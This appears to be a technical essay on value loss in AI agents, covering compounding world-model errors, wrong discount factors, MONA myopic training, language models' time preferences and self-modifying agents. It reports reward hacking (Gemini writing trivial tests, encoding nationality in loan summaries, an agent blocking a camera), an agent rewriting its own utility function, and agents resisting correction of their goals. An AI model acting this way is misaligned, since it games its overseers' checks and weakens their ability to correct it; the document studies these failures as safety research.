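| Steps ahead | a = 0.9 | a = 1 | a = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.065 | 0.1 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.099 | 0.5 | 11.6 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 1,378 |

When a = 0.9, old errors fade as new ones arrive, and the total error never exceeds 0.1. A room that loses heat to the outside behaves this way, so a small mistake about tonight's temperature hardly matters by tomorrow. When a = 1.1, the system is unstable, like a pencil balanced on its tip, and the earliest error soon outweighs any later one.

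Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, extended this calculation to a broad class of environments, including random ones. In place of a they use the Lipschitz constant K, the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two states. They measure errors by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance over which one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. A constant offset of 0.01 degrees then counts as 0.01. If every one-step prediction is within Δ of the truth, the error after t steps is at most

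Δ(1 + K + K² + … + Kᵗ⁻¹)

K can be the smaller of the real environment's constant and the model's. In deterministic linear systems like the one in the table, the error can reach this limit.

Asadi and colleagues also show that if the score changes by at most 1 per unit of distance and γK is below 1, the value of a policy is off by at most γΔ/((1−γ)(1−γK)). With γ = 0.99 and Δ = 0.01, this limit is about 9 for K = 0.9 and 99 for K = 1. Once K exceeds 1/γ, or about 1.01, errors can grow faster than discounting shrinks them. The formula then gives no limit, and only the cap on utility bounds the error.

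In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) trained neural networks to predict simulated linear systems. In stable systems, the prediction error soon levelled off. It was larger in systems closer to instability, and in unstable systems it grew too fast to plot. Across their tests, the system's dynamics affected the error more than the network's design did.

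Still, an amplification factor describes the worst case and can be a poor predictor of actual error. In *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, Song and Cai (2026) derived such a factor for models of networks, such as networks of software agents and the tools they call. In their theory, the bound on planning loss grows faster than linearly with plan length once γ times the factor exceeds 1. They then simulated networks of 50 nodes. When every node was linked to every other, the estimated factor was 225, but the typical error didn't grow between steps 4 and 32. In networks with a few heavily linked hubs, the factor was only 24, but all three runs diverged.

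### Error growth in learned world models

A learned world model is usually a neural network that predicts the next state, image or text from the current one and an action. To predict further ahead, it uses a rollout, in which each prediction becomes the input for the next. Recent measurements of how errors grow during rollouts range from explosive growth to almost none.

In *SmallWorlds*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2025) compared four kinds of network on simple physical tasks such as rolling, spinning and falling objects. One, which predicts how quickly the state changes, was accurate over short rollouts, but its error grew exponentially as the rollouts got longer. The other three networks' errors changed much less with rollout length. For a spinning object the error even fell, probably because the object comes to rest and is then easy to predict. So accuracy over one step is a poor guide to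 accuracy over many. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) recommends aiming for errors that stay bounded over the horizon needed for planning, not just a low one-step error.

Video models vary just as widely. In *World Reasoning Arena* (2026), eight models simulated the same sequence of nine actions from the same starting images. WAN 2.1 did worst, with its consistency score falling from about 90% to 30%. Three others scored below 60% after the seventh round. PAN's score stayed almost flat, which the researchers attribute to training that enforces consistency between neighbouring frames. PAN's developers built the benchmark, so an outside test would be stronger evidence.

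When a language model simulates a text environment, the harm from its errors depends largely on how orderly the environment is. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, let agents act inside a simulation by a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate of the replays by that of agents that had acted in the real environment from the start. This ratio was 91% to 96% in three rule-governed environments, such as a text version of household chores, but 67% on a mock shopping site.

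The shopping site also shows that actual losses can be much smaller than the upper bound from the coupling argument. The model predicted the site's next response exactly 79% of the time. If its errors were independent, only about 10% of ten-step rollouts would contain no errors. That bound counts every other rollout as a total loss, but many wrong details on a shopping page don't affect the task.

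An agent can also do well in a simulation because the simulation is wrong. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) tested a language model that simulated the same household chores from a prompt alone. Agents succeeded in 97% of attempts inside the simulation, but only 3% of their action sequences worked when replayed in the real environment. The simulator can produce an impossible result that lets the agent reach its goal, and then stay consistent with that result. A check for contradictions within the simulation would miss this error.

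A world model's errors can also grow slowly. In *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026), the share of simulated states that passed a check fell from 96.8% in the first five steps to 91.7% after step 25 for one type of language model, and from 96.1% to 89.4% for another. The paper calls this "bounded drift", but two periods are too few to tell whether the decline levels off.

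Predicting in fewer, longer steps can reduce compounding. In tests on robot recordings in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a single long prediction was more accurate than a chain of short ones when looking about 1.5 seconds or more ahead. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) uses a single prediction for the end of a whole sequence of actions. This removes the amplification by K, but the network has to learn a harder task, and its error may still grow with the length of the sequence. According to the paper, the benefit should outweigh the added difficulty mainly where K exceeds 1, which it describes as normal for chaotic systems and for robots that handle objects.

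### Replanning from fresh observations

An agent can also keep its rollouts from drifting far by observing the actual outcome and replanning. In the example with a = 1.1, the model's error reaches 11.6 after 50 steps without correction. Resetting x to its true value every five steps keeps the error to at most 0.061, and resetting it at every step keeps it to at most 0.01.

This doesn't weaken Theorem 11, because the agent in the theorem already observes the world at every step. The program with the risky valve setting can replan every hour. Each time, it sees an intact boiler, makes the same wrong estimate of the risk, and may choose the same setting again. A new observation corrects the plan's starting point, but the plan still depends on faulty predictions unless the agent also uses its experience to improve the model.

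Replanning from new observations helped a simulated robot arm, but the arm still failed often. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, had the arm plan towards an image of the finished task. With five-step rollouts, it succeeded in 23% of episodes when it saw only the first image, and in 30% when it observed and replanned after every step. With thirty-step rollouts, replanning raised success from 36% to 52%.

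The longer rollouts helped even though they gave errors more steps to build up, because the tasks took 16 to 53 steps and a five-step rollout ended far from the goal. In another test, Alrasheed and colleagues replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, which predicts perfectly. They kept the rollout at five steps and moved the target from five steps away to twenty, and success still fell from 92% to 41%. The learned model reached 40% at twenty steps, so prediction errors explain almost none of the failure at that distance. Longer rollouts don't always help, however. For the navigation system in *InJePA* (2026), prediction error rose by 19% between step 4 and step 8 of a rollout, and success was 64% with four-step plans but 58% with eight-step plans.

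*Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied a simulated robot that pushes a T-shaped block into position. Planning with a learned model, the robot solved 33.7 of 64 tasks on average when it replanned at every step and 16.8 when it replanned every four steps. Much of the apparent benefit of fresh observations came from the extra search that accompanied them. The drop was about as large when the planner used an exact model, which has no errors to compound. Running four times as many rounds of search at each replanning also brought the learned model's result back up to 34.2 tasks.

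Zhang and colleagues then made the table more slippery than in training, so the block kept sliding after a push. Even when it replanned at every step, a planner with the learned model now solved only 4 to 23 of the 64 tasks, depending on how slippery the table was. A planner with an exact model of the new table still solved 44 to 56.

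## What does it cost to discount the future at the wrong rate?

An agent with the right values and accurate predictions can still choose badly if it gives the future too little weight. Suppose the heating program gets one chance to overhaul its boiler. The overhaul leaves the rooms cold for 35 hours, which score 0, but every hour after that scores 1. If the program declines, the next 35 hours score 1, then the boiler fails for good and every later hour scores 0. At the intended discount factor of 0.99, the overhaul is worth 70.3 and declining is worth 29.7. A program with a discount factor of 0.98 values them at 24.7 and 25.3, so it declines and loses about 41 as measured at the intended factor.

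### The worst case for an impatient agent

Theorem 13 of Tětek and colleagues implies that this is close to the most an agent with that discount factor can lose. The proof compares the best plan by the intended discount factor γ* with the plan the agent chooses by its own lower factor γ. Let Δₜ be the expected score of the best plan at step t minus that of the chosen plan, which lies between −1 and 1. The agent rates its own plan at least as highly, so

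Δ₁ + γΔ₂ + γ²Δ₃ + … ≤ 0

Its loss by the intended discount factor is

Δ₁ + γ*Δ₂ + γ*²Δ₃ + …

To find the largest possible loss, we can raise the difference at some later step by a small amount x and lower the difference n steps earlier by γⁿx. This leaves the first sum unchanged and raises the second, because γ* is larger than γ and so gives the later step more weight. We can repeat this change until all the early differences are −1 and all the later ones are 1. In the worst case, the agent chooses between 1 unit per step for k steps followed by nothing, and nothing for k steps followed by 1 unit per step forever.

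The agent is indifferent between these when 1 − γᵏ = γᵏ, which means γᵏ = 1/2, or k = −1/log₂ γ. If it takes the early reward, it loses

γ*ᵏ/(1−γ*) − (1−γ*ᵏ)/(1−γ*) = (2γ*ᵏ − 1)/(1−γ*)

The table gives this loss for an intended discount factor of 0.99, where no value can exceed 100.

| Agent's discount factor | Effective horizon | k | Attainable value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.989 | 91 | 62.7 | 53.3 | 6.5 |
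| 0.98 | 50 | 34.3 | 70.8 | 41.7 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 13.5 | 87.3 | 74.6 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 93.6 | 87.2 |

Since k is rarely a whole number, the theorem's exact formula allows an intermediate score at the step where the two plans switch. For 0.98 and 0.9, it gives the same losses to one decimal place. The paper's simplified formula has 1/log₂ γ in the exponent, without the minus sign. That must be a mistake, because it would give a loss of 182 for γ = 0.98, and the proof defines k with the minus sign.

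The loss depends almost entirely on r, the ratio of the agent's effective horizon to the intended one. The agent can lose a share of about 2^(1−r) − 1 of the maximum value. An agent with half the intended horizon can therefore lose about 41% of the maximum, whether the intended horizon is 100 steps or 1,000.

None of this depends on t. The proof compares two plans from the present history onward, regardless of how the agent got there, so the result is the same with or without self-modification. An agent with γ = 0.9 can lose up to 87 out of 100 in both its first hour and hour 5 million, so its misalignment is bounded, but the bound allows it to lose most of the available value.

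### When a wrong discount factor costs nothing

In the overhaul example, the program's decision switches at a discount factor of about 0.9804, where γ³⁵ = 1/2. With 0.981, 0.99 or 0.999, it orders the overhaul and loses nothing, but with 0.98 it skips it and loses 41. A slightly wrong discount factor may thus be harmless or cause a large loss, depending on which side of the threshold it falls.

Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, proved that such a threshold exists for every problem with finitely many states and actions in which the agent can see the current state. They call it the Blackwell discount factor. Any policy that is best for one discount factor above the threshold is also best for every other discount factor between the threshold and 1, and it earns the highest long-run average score per step.

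The proof builds on David Blackwell's work from 1962. For a fixed policy, the values of the states solve a set of linear equations, and each value is a ratio of two polynomials in the discount factor γ. The difference between two policies' values in a given state is also such a ratio, so unless it is always zero, it is zero at only finitely many discount factors. Only finitely many policies assign one action to each state, so there is some discount factor below 1 above which their ranking no longer changes.

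Theorem 13 is compatible with this because both discount factors are fixed first, and the environment is then chosen so that its threshold lies between them. A designer instead has one environment and doesn't know its threshold. Grand-Clément and Petrik derive an upper limit on the threshold for problems whose rewards and probabilities are fractions. They do this by calculating how close together the roots can be in a polynomial that always has 1 as a root.

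The threshold for the discount factor γ can be very close to 1. Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent that can stay where it is for a small reward per step or walk n steps without reward to a place that gives a reward of 1 per step. Staying looks better whenever the small reward exceeds γⁿ. If the small reward is 0.1, the agent needs a discount factor above 0.977 to walk 100 steps, above 0.9977 to walk 1,000, and above 0.99977 to walk 10,000. Researchers often set the discount factor to around 0.9 or try a few values, and Denis points out that they become less likely to find one that works as the distance grows. Even a value above the threshold may not be enough for an agent that chooses imperfectly, because the two plans are worth almost the same when the discount factor is just above the threshold.

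The same threshold matters when developers train language models to reason. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) treats each token of reasoning, a word or part of one, as a step and rewards only a correct final answer. Suppose one method of solving a problem takes 100 tokens and succeeds 90% of the time, while another takes 200 tokens and succeeds 95% of the time. Discounted training favours the more accurate method only if γ is above about 0.9995.

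Ayoub and colleagues prove that, for a finite set of policies, a discount factor above the threshold has no effect on accuracy and only favours the shortest of the most accurate policies. In their experiments on mathematics problems, mild discounting made answers substantially shorter at the same accuracy. Heavier discounting shortened them further but reduced accuracy.

### When actions have little effect on later states

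An agent that can't influence the future loses nothing by ignoring it. Jiang, Singh and Tewari (2016), in *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, looked for properties of an environment that limit the cost of a short horizon. Lefebvre and Durand (2024), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, restate one of their limits, taking the Blackwell discount factor as the intended one:

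d·κ·(γ* − γ) / ((1 − γ*)(1 − γ*(1 − d)))

The quantity d measures how much the agent's choice of action can affect the next state. It is the largest total variation distance between the next-state probabilities of two actions in the same state, which is half of what Jiang and colleagues call the action variation. The quantity κ is the largest difference in value between any two states, calculated with the agent's own discount factor and best policy.

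With γ* = 0.99 and γ = 0.98, κ is at most 50. If an action can fully determine the next state, so that d = 1, the limit on the loss is 50, not far above the 41.7 of Theorem 13. With d = 0.01 the limit is still 25, because a small influence at every step adds up over the horizon, just as prediction errors do. The limit drops to about 4.5 with d = 0.001 and to 0 with d = 0. When d = 0, actions don't affect later states, so an agent that looks only at the current step does as well as any other. Lefebvre and Durand suggest that this describes recommender systems in which today's recommendation doesn't affect how well tomorrow's does.

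The limit is also small when no state is much worse than another. If the agent can always recover quickly, so that κ is only 2, it can't lose more than 2 even with d = 1. The loss is large in the overhaul example because one of its states is permanent ruin.

These limits assume an accurate model. Jiang and colleagues note that a shorter horizon can even improve the agent's choices when its model is learned from limited data.

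### An agent that is too patient

The method behind Theorem 13 also covers excessive patience, as Tětek and colleagues point out. The trade in the proof now works in the opposite direction, and the worst-case agent gives up 1 unit per step for k steps to get 1 unit per step afterwards, when it should have taken the early reward. With γᵏ = 1/2 as before, it loses

(1 − 2γ*ᵏ)/(1−γ*)

If the designers intend 0.98 and the agent uses 0.99, k is 69 and the loss is 25 out of a maximum of 50. An agent with double the intended horizon can therefore lose 50% of the maximum value, compared with 41% for an agent with half the intended horizon, and one with ten times the intended horizon can lose almost all of it. Choosing a discount factor that is too high is safe only if both it and the intended one are above the Blackwell discount factor.

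Training without any discount is a mild example of using the wrong rate. Every token of reasoning takes computing time, so developers prefer a short correct answer to a long one, but a model trained with γ = 1 on correctness alone gets the same reward for both. Ayoub and colleagues note that reinforcement learning can lengthen a model's answers, and they apply a slight discount so that a correct answer earns less reward the longer it is.

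### Plans that the agent later wants to revise

With exponential discounting, an agent that makes a plan and learns nothing new will still want to follow it later. Other ways of discounting don't have this property. Hyperbolic discounting, the usual description of how people treat delays, gives a reward n steps away a weight of 1/(1 + cn), where c is a constant. The weight falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly.

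Suppose c = 0.1 and an agent must choose between an hour with a score of 0.6, 20 hours from now, and an hour with a score of 1, 30 hours from now. The weights are 1/3 and 1/4, so the options are worth 0.2 and 0.25, and the agent plans to wait for the better hour. Twenty hours later, the first option is immediate and worth 0.6, while the second is 10 hours away and worth 0.5. The agent now takes the first, abandoning its plan even though it has made no calculation errors and learned nothing new. An exponential discounter would compare 0.6 with γ¹⁰ both times, so it would reach the same answer.

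The economist Robert Strotz analysed such reversals in 1955, and Tětek and colleagues cite him for their assumption of exponential discounting. In *General Time Consistent Discounting* (2014), Lattimore and Hutter consider agents whose discounting changes with age. Such an agent stays consistent if, at every age, it weights the remaining steps in the same proportions as it did at the start.

For an inconsistent agent, "value loss" has no single meaning because it depends on whether we judge a choice by the agent's earlier or later weights. An agent that foresees its preferences reversing also has a reason to restrict its own later choices. If it can modify itself, it may install a policy that waits for the better hour, whatever it would later prefer. Hyperbolic weights also shrink so slowly that a constant reward has an infinite discounted total over an endless future. The 1/(1−γ) limit on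 value then no longer holds, so bounds that depend on it don't apply.

### Short-sightedness on purpose

An agent with a long horizon can make useful plans, but also plans that its designers wouldn't want. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) therefore propose training agents to be short-sighted. They want to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in an unwanted way by combining steps that wouldn't have earned it separately.

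Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts an agent's actions to increase the sum of present and future rewards. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) adjusts each action only to increase the reward for that action, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. This alone would make the agent useless for many long tasks, so MONA adds an approval reward, in which an overseer judges how much the action will help later on. The overseer must base this judgment on foresight, not on what happened afterwards.

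Theorem 3.1 in the paper states that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all later states and rewards, including the means people use to evaluate it, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only its current state and current rewards. Those rewards include the approval, so a MONA agent may still learn to make an action look better than it is, but it gains nothing from preparing a trick for a later step.

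In theory, an agent that looked one step ahead would choose as well as a perfectly patient one if reward plus approval always equalled the value of everything that follows an action. If the sum is off by at most ε, the agent loses at most 2ε of value with each choice, and at most 2ε/(1−γ*) in total. In the running example, the agent could lose 20 in total because of an error of 0.1 out of 100. MONA replaces an error in discounting with errors in the overseer's judgement, and the overseer has to be quite accurate if the horizon is long.

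Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both.

- In a programming task, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned reward for correct tests and for passing them. With ordinary training it learned to write tests that were correct but trivial, then code that passed them without solving the problem. The MONA model earned less reward but did better on a separate set of thorough tests.
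- In a loan task, the same type of model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the rewritten text. The data made nationality a perfect guide to the right decision, while cash flow was right only 70% of the time. The ordinary model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary. For instance, it described identical finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Changing only the nationality sharply reduced its score, but had no effect on the MONA model's.
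- In a simple grid world called Camera Dropbox, an agent should push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees this happen. With a long horizon, the agent learned to block the camera and push in two boxes. With a horizon of one step and good approval, it pushed in one box as intended.

In the grid world, longer horizons made the camera trick more likely. When the approval was noisy, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to complete the task at all, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without the trick.

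In the loan task, a short-sighted agent could still learn the hack, depending on the source of its approval. In one version, a frozen copy of a model made the loan decision, and the outcome served as the approval. The agent soon learned to slip nationality into its summary in a way that swayed the frozen model, so the hack came back.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, examined the released data from a neural-network version of the grid world. The ordinary agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never blocked it and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Heath then replaced MONA's perfect approval with approval from a model that had learned to predict intended and hacking behaviour. The best of these agents showed no hacking either, but behaved as intended in only 11.9% of cases. Heath trained it for just 1,536 steps, compared with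 about a million in the original experiments, and attributes the low figure to this. The absence of hacking is weak evidence that the learned approval prevents it, because an agent that mostly fails at the task may not have learned enough to cheat.

The most obvious of several arguments against training agents this way is that it makes them less capable. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought the move was a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. MONA prevents an agent from learning plans that people don't understand, whether those plans are harmful or excellent.

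Short-sightedness also doesn't prevent a hack that takes only one step. In the programming task, a model could still write code that looks up the expected test results. A model could also flatter a user in a single reply. Farquhar and colleagues recommend choosing steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate, but acknowledge that this could severely restrict a highly capable agent.

Richard Ngo raised a deeper objection in 2020, that training for short-term reward doesn't guarantee an agent without long-term aims. Farquhar and colleagues accept this as a limitation. Language models learn to predict one token at a time and still write coherent paragraphs. Similarly, an agent may acquire goals or a "character" elsewhere in its training and pursue multi-step plans that MONA never rewarded, because MONA removes one incentive for such plans but not the ability to make them.

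Farquhar and colleagues considered monitoring sufficient for the systems of early 2025 and didn't recommend MONA for them. They expect MONA to become useful when people can no longer recognise bad plans. The experiments support the claim that a shorter training horizon can remove a particular hack, but the language-model tasks had only two steps, and the researchers designed all three settings to make a hack available. It is still unknown how much MONA would reduce an agent's ability on long, realistic tasks.

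### Time preferences of language models

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues measured how language models discount the future by offering them a choice between $1,000 immediately and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they worked out the later sum that a model valued as much as $1,000 now. Answers from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, closely followed a hyperbolic curve and fitted an exponential one poorly. Across models, the hyperbolic fit improved with size and the exponential fit got worse. The researchers left out models whose answers formed no consistent curve, so the results apply only to models that discount in a regular way.

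If larger models do discount hyperbolically, the assumption of exponential discounting fails for them, and they might reverse their plans like the agent that waits for the better hour. The experiment didn't test this directly, because every choice included an immediate payment. To detect a reversal, the researchers would have to offer the same pair of rewards twice, once well in advance and again when the earlier reward is near.

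In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave models a standard 27-choice questionnaire that psychologists also give to people. The models' discount constants were below 0.005, compared with about 0.013 for people. If delays are measured in days, as is usual for this questionnaire, a reward loses half its value after about 77 days for a person and after more than 200 days for a model. But the preference wasn't stable, because letting a model reason before answering made a version with 4 billion parameters less patient and one with 8 billion more patient.

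Other tests cast doubt on whether a single discount constant describes such models. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) varied both the delay and the extra amount offered for waiting. A consistent discounter should choose the later reward more often as the extra amount rises and less often as the delay grows. Most of the models tested, including several that reason before answering, didn't show this pattern. One model that didn't was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, from the same family as the main model studied by Rios-Sialer and colleagues.

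A model may also be imitating people. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reproduces an exchange in which a model gave an impatient answer about small sums of money. When it was asked to explain the answer, its explanation was that it had no preferences of its own and had used a discount rate typical of humans. That explanation is poor evidence of how the model produced its answer. Still, answers about hypothetical dollars may reflect what a model has learned about people from its training data and reveal little about how it would weigh the future while acting as an agent. So none of the measured constants can simply replace γ in Theorem 13.

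Another test by Rios-Sialer and colleagues is closer to an agent's task because it has a right answer. They asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, with a deadline by which the money had to arrive. With a deadline of one to five years, only the smaller sum arrives in time. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model chose the larger sum about half the time, depending mainly on the order of the options. Only leading commercial models, such as GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude models, were right in 95% to 100% of cases. The smaller Claude models did so with a crude rule that failed for longer deadlines.

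Rios-Sialer and colleagues also changed the small Qwen3 model's time preference by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to its internal activity at one layer. This made the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one about 3.4 times as high. Reversing the pattern pushed the model towards short-term answers. When they strengthened the pattern further, the quality of the model's text declined.

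## Why can imperfect choices grow worse when an agent can change itself?

An agent may have the right values, an accurate world model and the right discount factor, and still choose slightly worse than it could. Suppose the heating program's first choice loses 0.01 of an attainable value of 100. If all its later choices meet the same standard, its value loss never exceeds 0.01. But suppose the first choice also determines which program will run the building from the next hour on. The same loss of 0.01 could then come from choosing a successor that turns the heating off for good 917 hours later. Theorem 7 of Tětek and colleagues describes this case and qualifies an older argument that rational agents protect themselves from harmful changes.

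### The argument that a rational agent keeps its goals

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain tendencies unless something counteracts them. One is to preserve their goals, because an agent is more likely to get what it wants if its later versions want it too. A talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), gives the example of an agent that loves books until an arsonist persuades it to adopt the goal of burning them. The agent then works against what it originally wanted, so while it still loves books it has good reason to guard its utility function. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) gives a milder example of a chess robot that would resist acquiring a taste for checkers because it would then play less chess.

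Omohundro allows three exceptions. First, a utility function may refer to itself, for instance by rewarding time during which the stored function is zero. Second, it may take up so much memory that the agent gains by deleting parts it never expects to use. Third, the agent may be in conflict with other agents, an exception Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman. It may deter attacks by visibly acquiring a taste for revenge even when revenge harms it, and may deter blackmail by visibly coming to hate giving in. In a blog post on a paper with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy, Haggstrom (2020) also identifies interaction with other agents as the setting in which the theory needs careful scrutiny.

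*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) proves part of this argument. Its agent chooses an action and a successor policy together, always taking the pair with the highest value, and the proof shows that no other policy can be strictly better than its present one. If another policy had a strictly higher value in some history, it would also have to do strictly better than the present policy after at least one possible observation. But that is impossible, because the present policy already makes the best choice of action and successor in every history.

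The proof assumes a constant discount factor and a program that the environment can neither read nor alter. It also assumes that the agent keeps its current policy unless a change would be strictly better. Hibbard warns that real agents may make mistakes.

### Three ways to judge a change to oneself

Everitt and colleagues removed the assumption about ties and asked which agents the argument applies to. They distinguished three kinds of agent by how each calculates the value of changing itself.

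| Agent | Utility function it uses to score the future | Policy it expects to choose later actions | Attitude to self-modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Either | Seeks it |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | Indifferent |
| Realistic | The present one | The one it will have by then | Avoids harmful changes |

Their example is a generally intelligent agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. It receives a reward between 0 and 1, depending on whether its move was legal and whether someone has just won. Its designers want it to play chess well. But a bug in the interface lets the agent type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

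A hedonistic agent types the command. By its own calculation, it then gets 1 at every step, for a total of 1/(1−γ), which no other policy can beat (Theorem 14). Its moves on the board no longer matter to it. In the worst case Everitt and colleagues describe, it cares only about surviving to keep collecting perfect scores.

An ignorant agent sees no reason to type the command or to avoid it. It calculates as though its current policy will keep choosing its actions, whatever successor it installs. Theorem 15 compares two policies that differ only in the successor they install at one step, and shows that an ignorant agent values them equally. The agent may therefore damage itself by accident, even though its choices are optimal by its own calculation.

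A realistic agent does not use the command. It foresees that its successor would be content with any move and would win fewer games, and it evaluates that outcome with its present utility function.

Theorem 16 generalises this last case. If the initial policy is the best one by the realistic calculation, every later policy that the agent installs also chooses as well as possible. The proof goes step by step:

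1. The policy at step 1 makes the best choice, by assumption.
2. Suppose the policy at step t also makes the best choice. That choice includes the successor for step t+1.
3. If the successor would choose badly after some observation, the agent could have installed the original policy instead. The original does at least as well after every observation and strictly better after that one.
4. Every observation has a probability above zero in this model, so installing the original would have had a higher value. The choice at step t would then not have been the best, which contradicts step 2.

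The agent may still change itself in harmless ways, such as to run faster. Its successor may also contain bad instructions for histories that can never occur. Changes to goals need no separate treatment for a realistic agent, because a new utility function matters to it only by changing its later actions.

Everitt and colleagues concede that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological", since an agent that correctly foresees the effects of every change and always picks the best option doesn't harm itself. The result depends on conditions, some of which are hard to meet. The agent must know exactly how each change will affect its behaviour, which they name as the next assumption to relax. The theorem also doesn't rule out the chess agent tampering with the program that reports its reward, since this changes its observations and not the agent itself. Protecting the present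 utility function can also be a fault. Besides resisting correction, a realistic agent may turn off its own exploration, because trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers expected utility in the short term.

### How a small allowance grows

Tětek and colleagues keep the realistic calculation but allow the first choice to fall short of the best by up to ε. The induction then fails. A loss from step 2 onwards counts only γ times as much at step 1, so the successor can be worse than the best by up to ε/γ on average. Its own successor can be worse by up to ε/γ², and this limit grows by a factor of 1/γ with each step.

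Their proof makes the comparison in one move. Let δ be the average value that the agent loses at step t because its current policy is in charge and not the original one. Now imagine an agent that acts in the same way until step t and then restores the original policy. Judged from step 1, it would be better by γᵗ⁻¹·δ. Since the first choice was within ε of the best, this difference can't exceed ε, and so

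δ ≤ ε/γᵗ⁻¹

No loss can exceed the most that is attainable, so Theorem 7 gives the limit

min( ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1−γ) )

The argument also works if the imaginary agent switches to the best possible policy at step t. The limit therefore covers the whole value loss at time t, not only the difference from the original policy.

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the permitted loss is 0.01 at step 1, 0.027 at step 100, 1 at about step 460 and 11 at step 700. The next table shows how the discount factor affects how fast this loss grows, with ε = 0.01 in each row.

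| Discount factor | Most that can be lost | Steps for the permitted loss to double | Step at which it reaches the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 67 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 918 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 11,509 |

Heavier discounting speeds up the decline because it makes later losses look smaller from the start. For the heating program, the maximum comes at step 918, a little over five weeks in. Better optimization delays it only slightly. Halving ε delays it by 69 hours, and making ε a million times smaller delays it to about step 2,290.

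Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that loses almost exactly this much. It has two actions, one that scores 1 and one that scores 0, and a numbered series of policies, each of which installs the next. With the running example's numbers, policies 1 to 917 take the good action and all later ones take the bad action. Measured from step 1, the loss from the bad actions is 0.99⁹¹⁷ × 100, or about 0.0099, so the first choice just meets the standard. Measured from step 850, the loss is about 50, and from step 918 it is 100. In general, the agent's loss is within a factor of γ of the limit, so no proof could lower the limit by much.

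The limit applies to the average over possible histories, and a single history can go much worse. Suppose the thermometers have a chance of 1 in 10,000 of giving an odd first reading. The program installs a successor that works perfectly after any other reading but shuts the heating down forever after the odd one. From step 1 this costs 0.0001 × 99, or 0.0099, which again meets the standard. If the odd reading does come, the program has lost everything by step 2. (This follows an example of Tětek and colleagues, but their text attaches the loss to the common reading. That must be a slip, because the agent would then fail the standard.)

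### Why perfect choice prevents the decline

If ε is 0, the permitted loss is 0 at every step, however large 1/γᵗ⁻¹ becomes. Tětek and colleagues use this in Corollary 15 to prove Theorem 16 again, with a much shorter proof. They add that the result holds only with probability 1, and that a counterexample to the theorem's original, stricter wording is easy to find. Such a counterexample would need a zero-probability observation, but both papers' definitions of a belief exclude these.

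The corollary also explains why the agents with the wrong values, model or discount factor don't decline. Each accepts only successors at least as good by its own mistaken calculation, so it never has an allowance to pass on and enlarge.

The difference has little to do with the initial size of the error. An agent whose scores are off by 0.01 has a constant limit of 2. The limit for an ε-optimizer with ε = 0.01 starts far below 2, but it passes 2 at step 529 and keeps rising.

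Theorem 11, the result for wrong models, holds only if the ε-ignorant agent knows exactly what each possible successor would do in every history, even though it misjudges how the world will respond to its actions. The ignorant agent of Everitt and colleagues shows what can happen without that knowledge. It may have a perfect model of the building and choose perfectly by its own calculation, yet install a program that ruins everything because it is wrong about who will make the later choices. Theorem 11 doesn't cover this kind of error, so an agent's model of its successor needs a separate guarantee.

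### A standard that applies only once

Theorem 7 requires the agent to be within ε of the best only at the start. However, when Tětek and colleagues introduce ε-optimizers, they describe the loss as at most ε in any situation the agent could get into. If this description held for the agent in the theorem, there would be no growth, because the value loss would be at most ε at every step.

The numbered policies fail this stricter test at step 2, where the loss from the coming ruin is 0.01004, slightly more than the permitted 0.01. An inspector who reapplied the original standard after one hour would already have found a very small violation.

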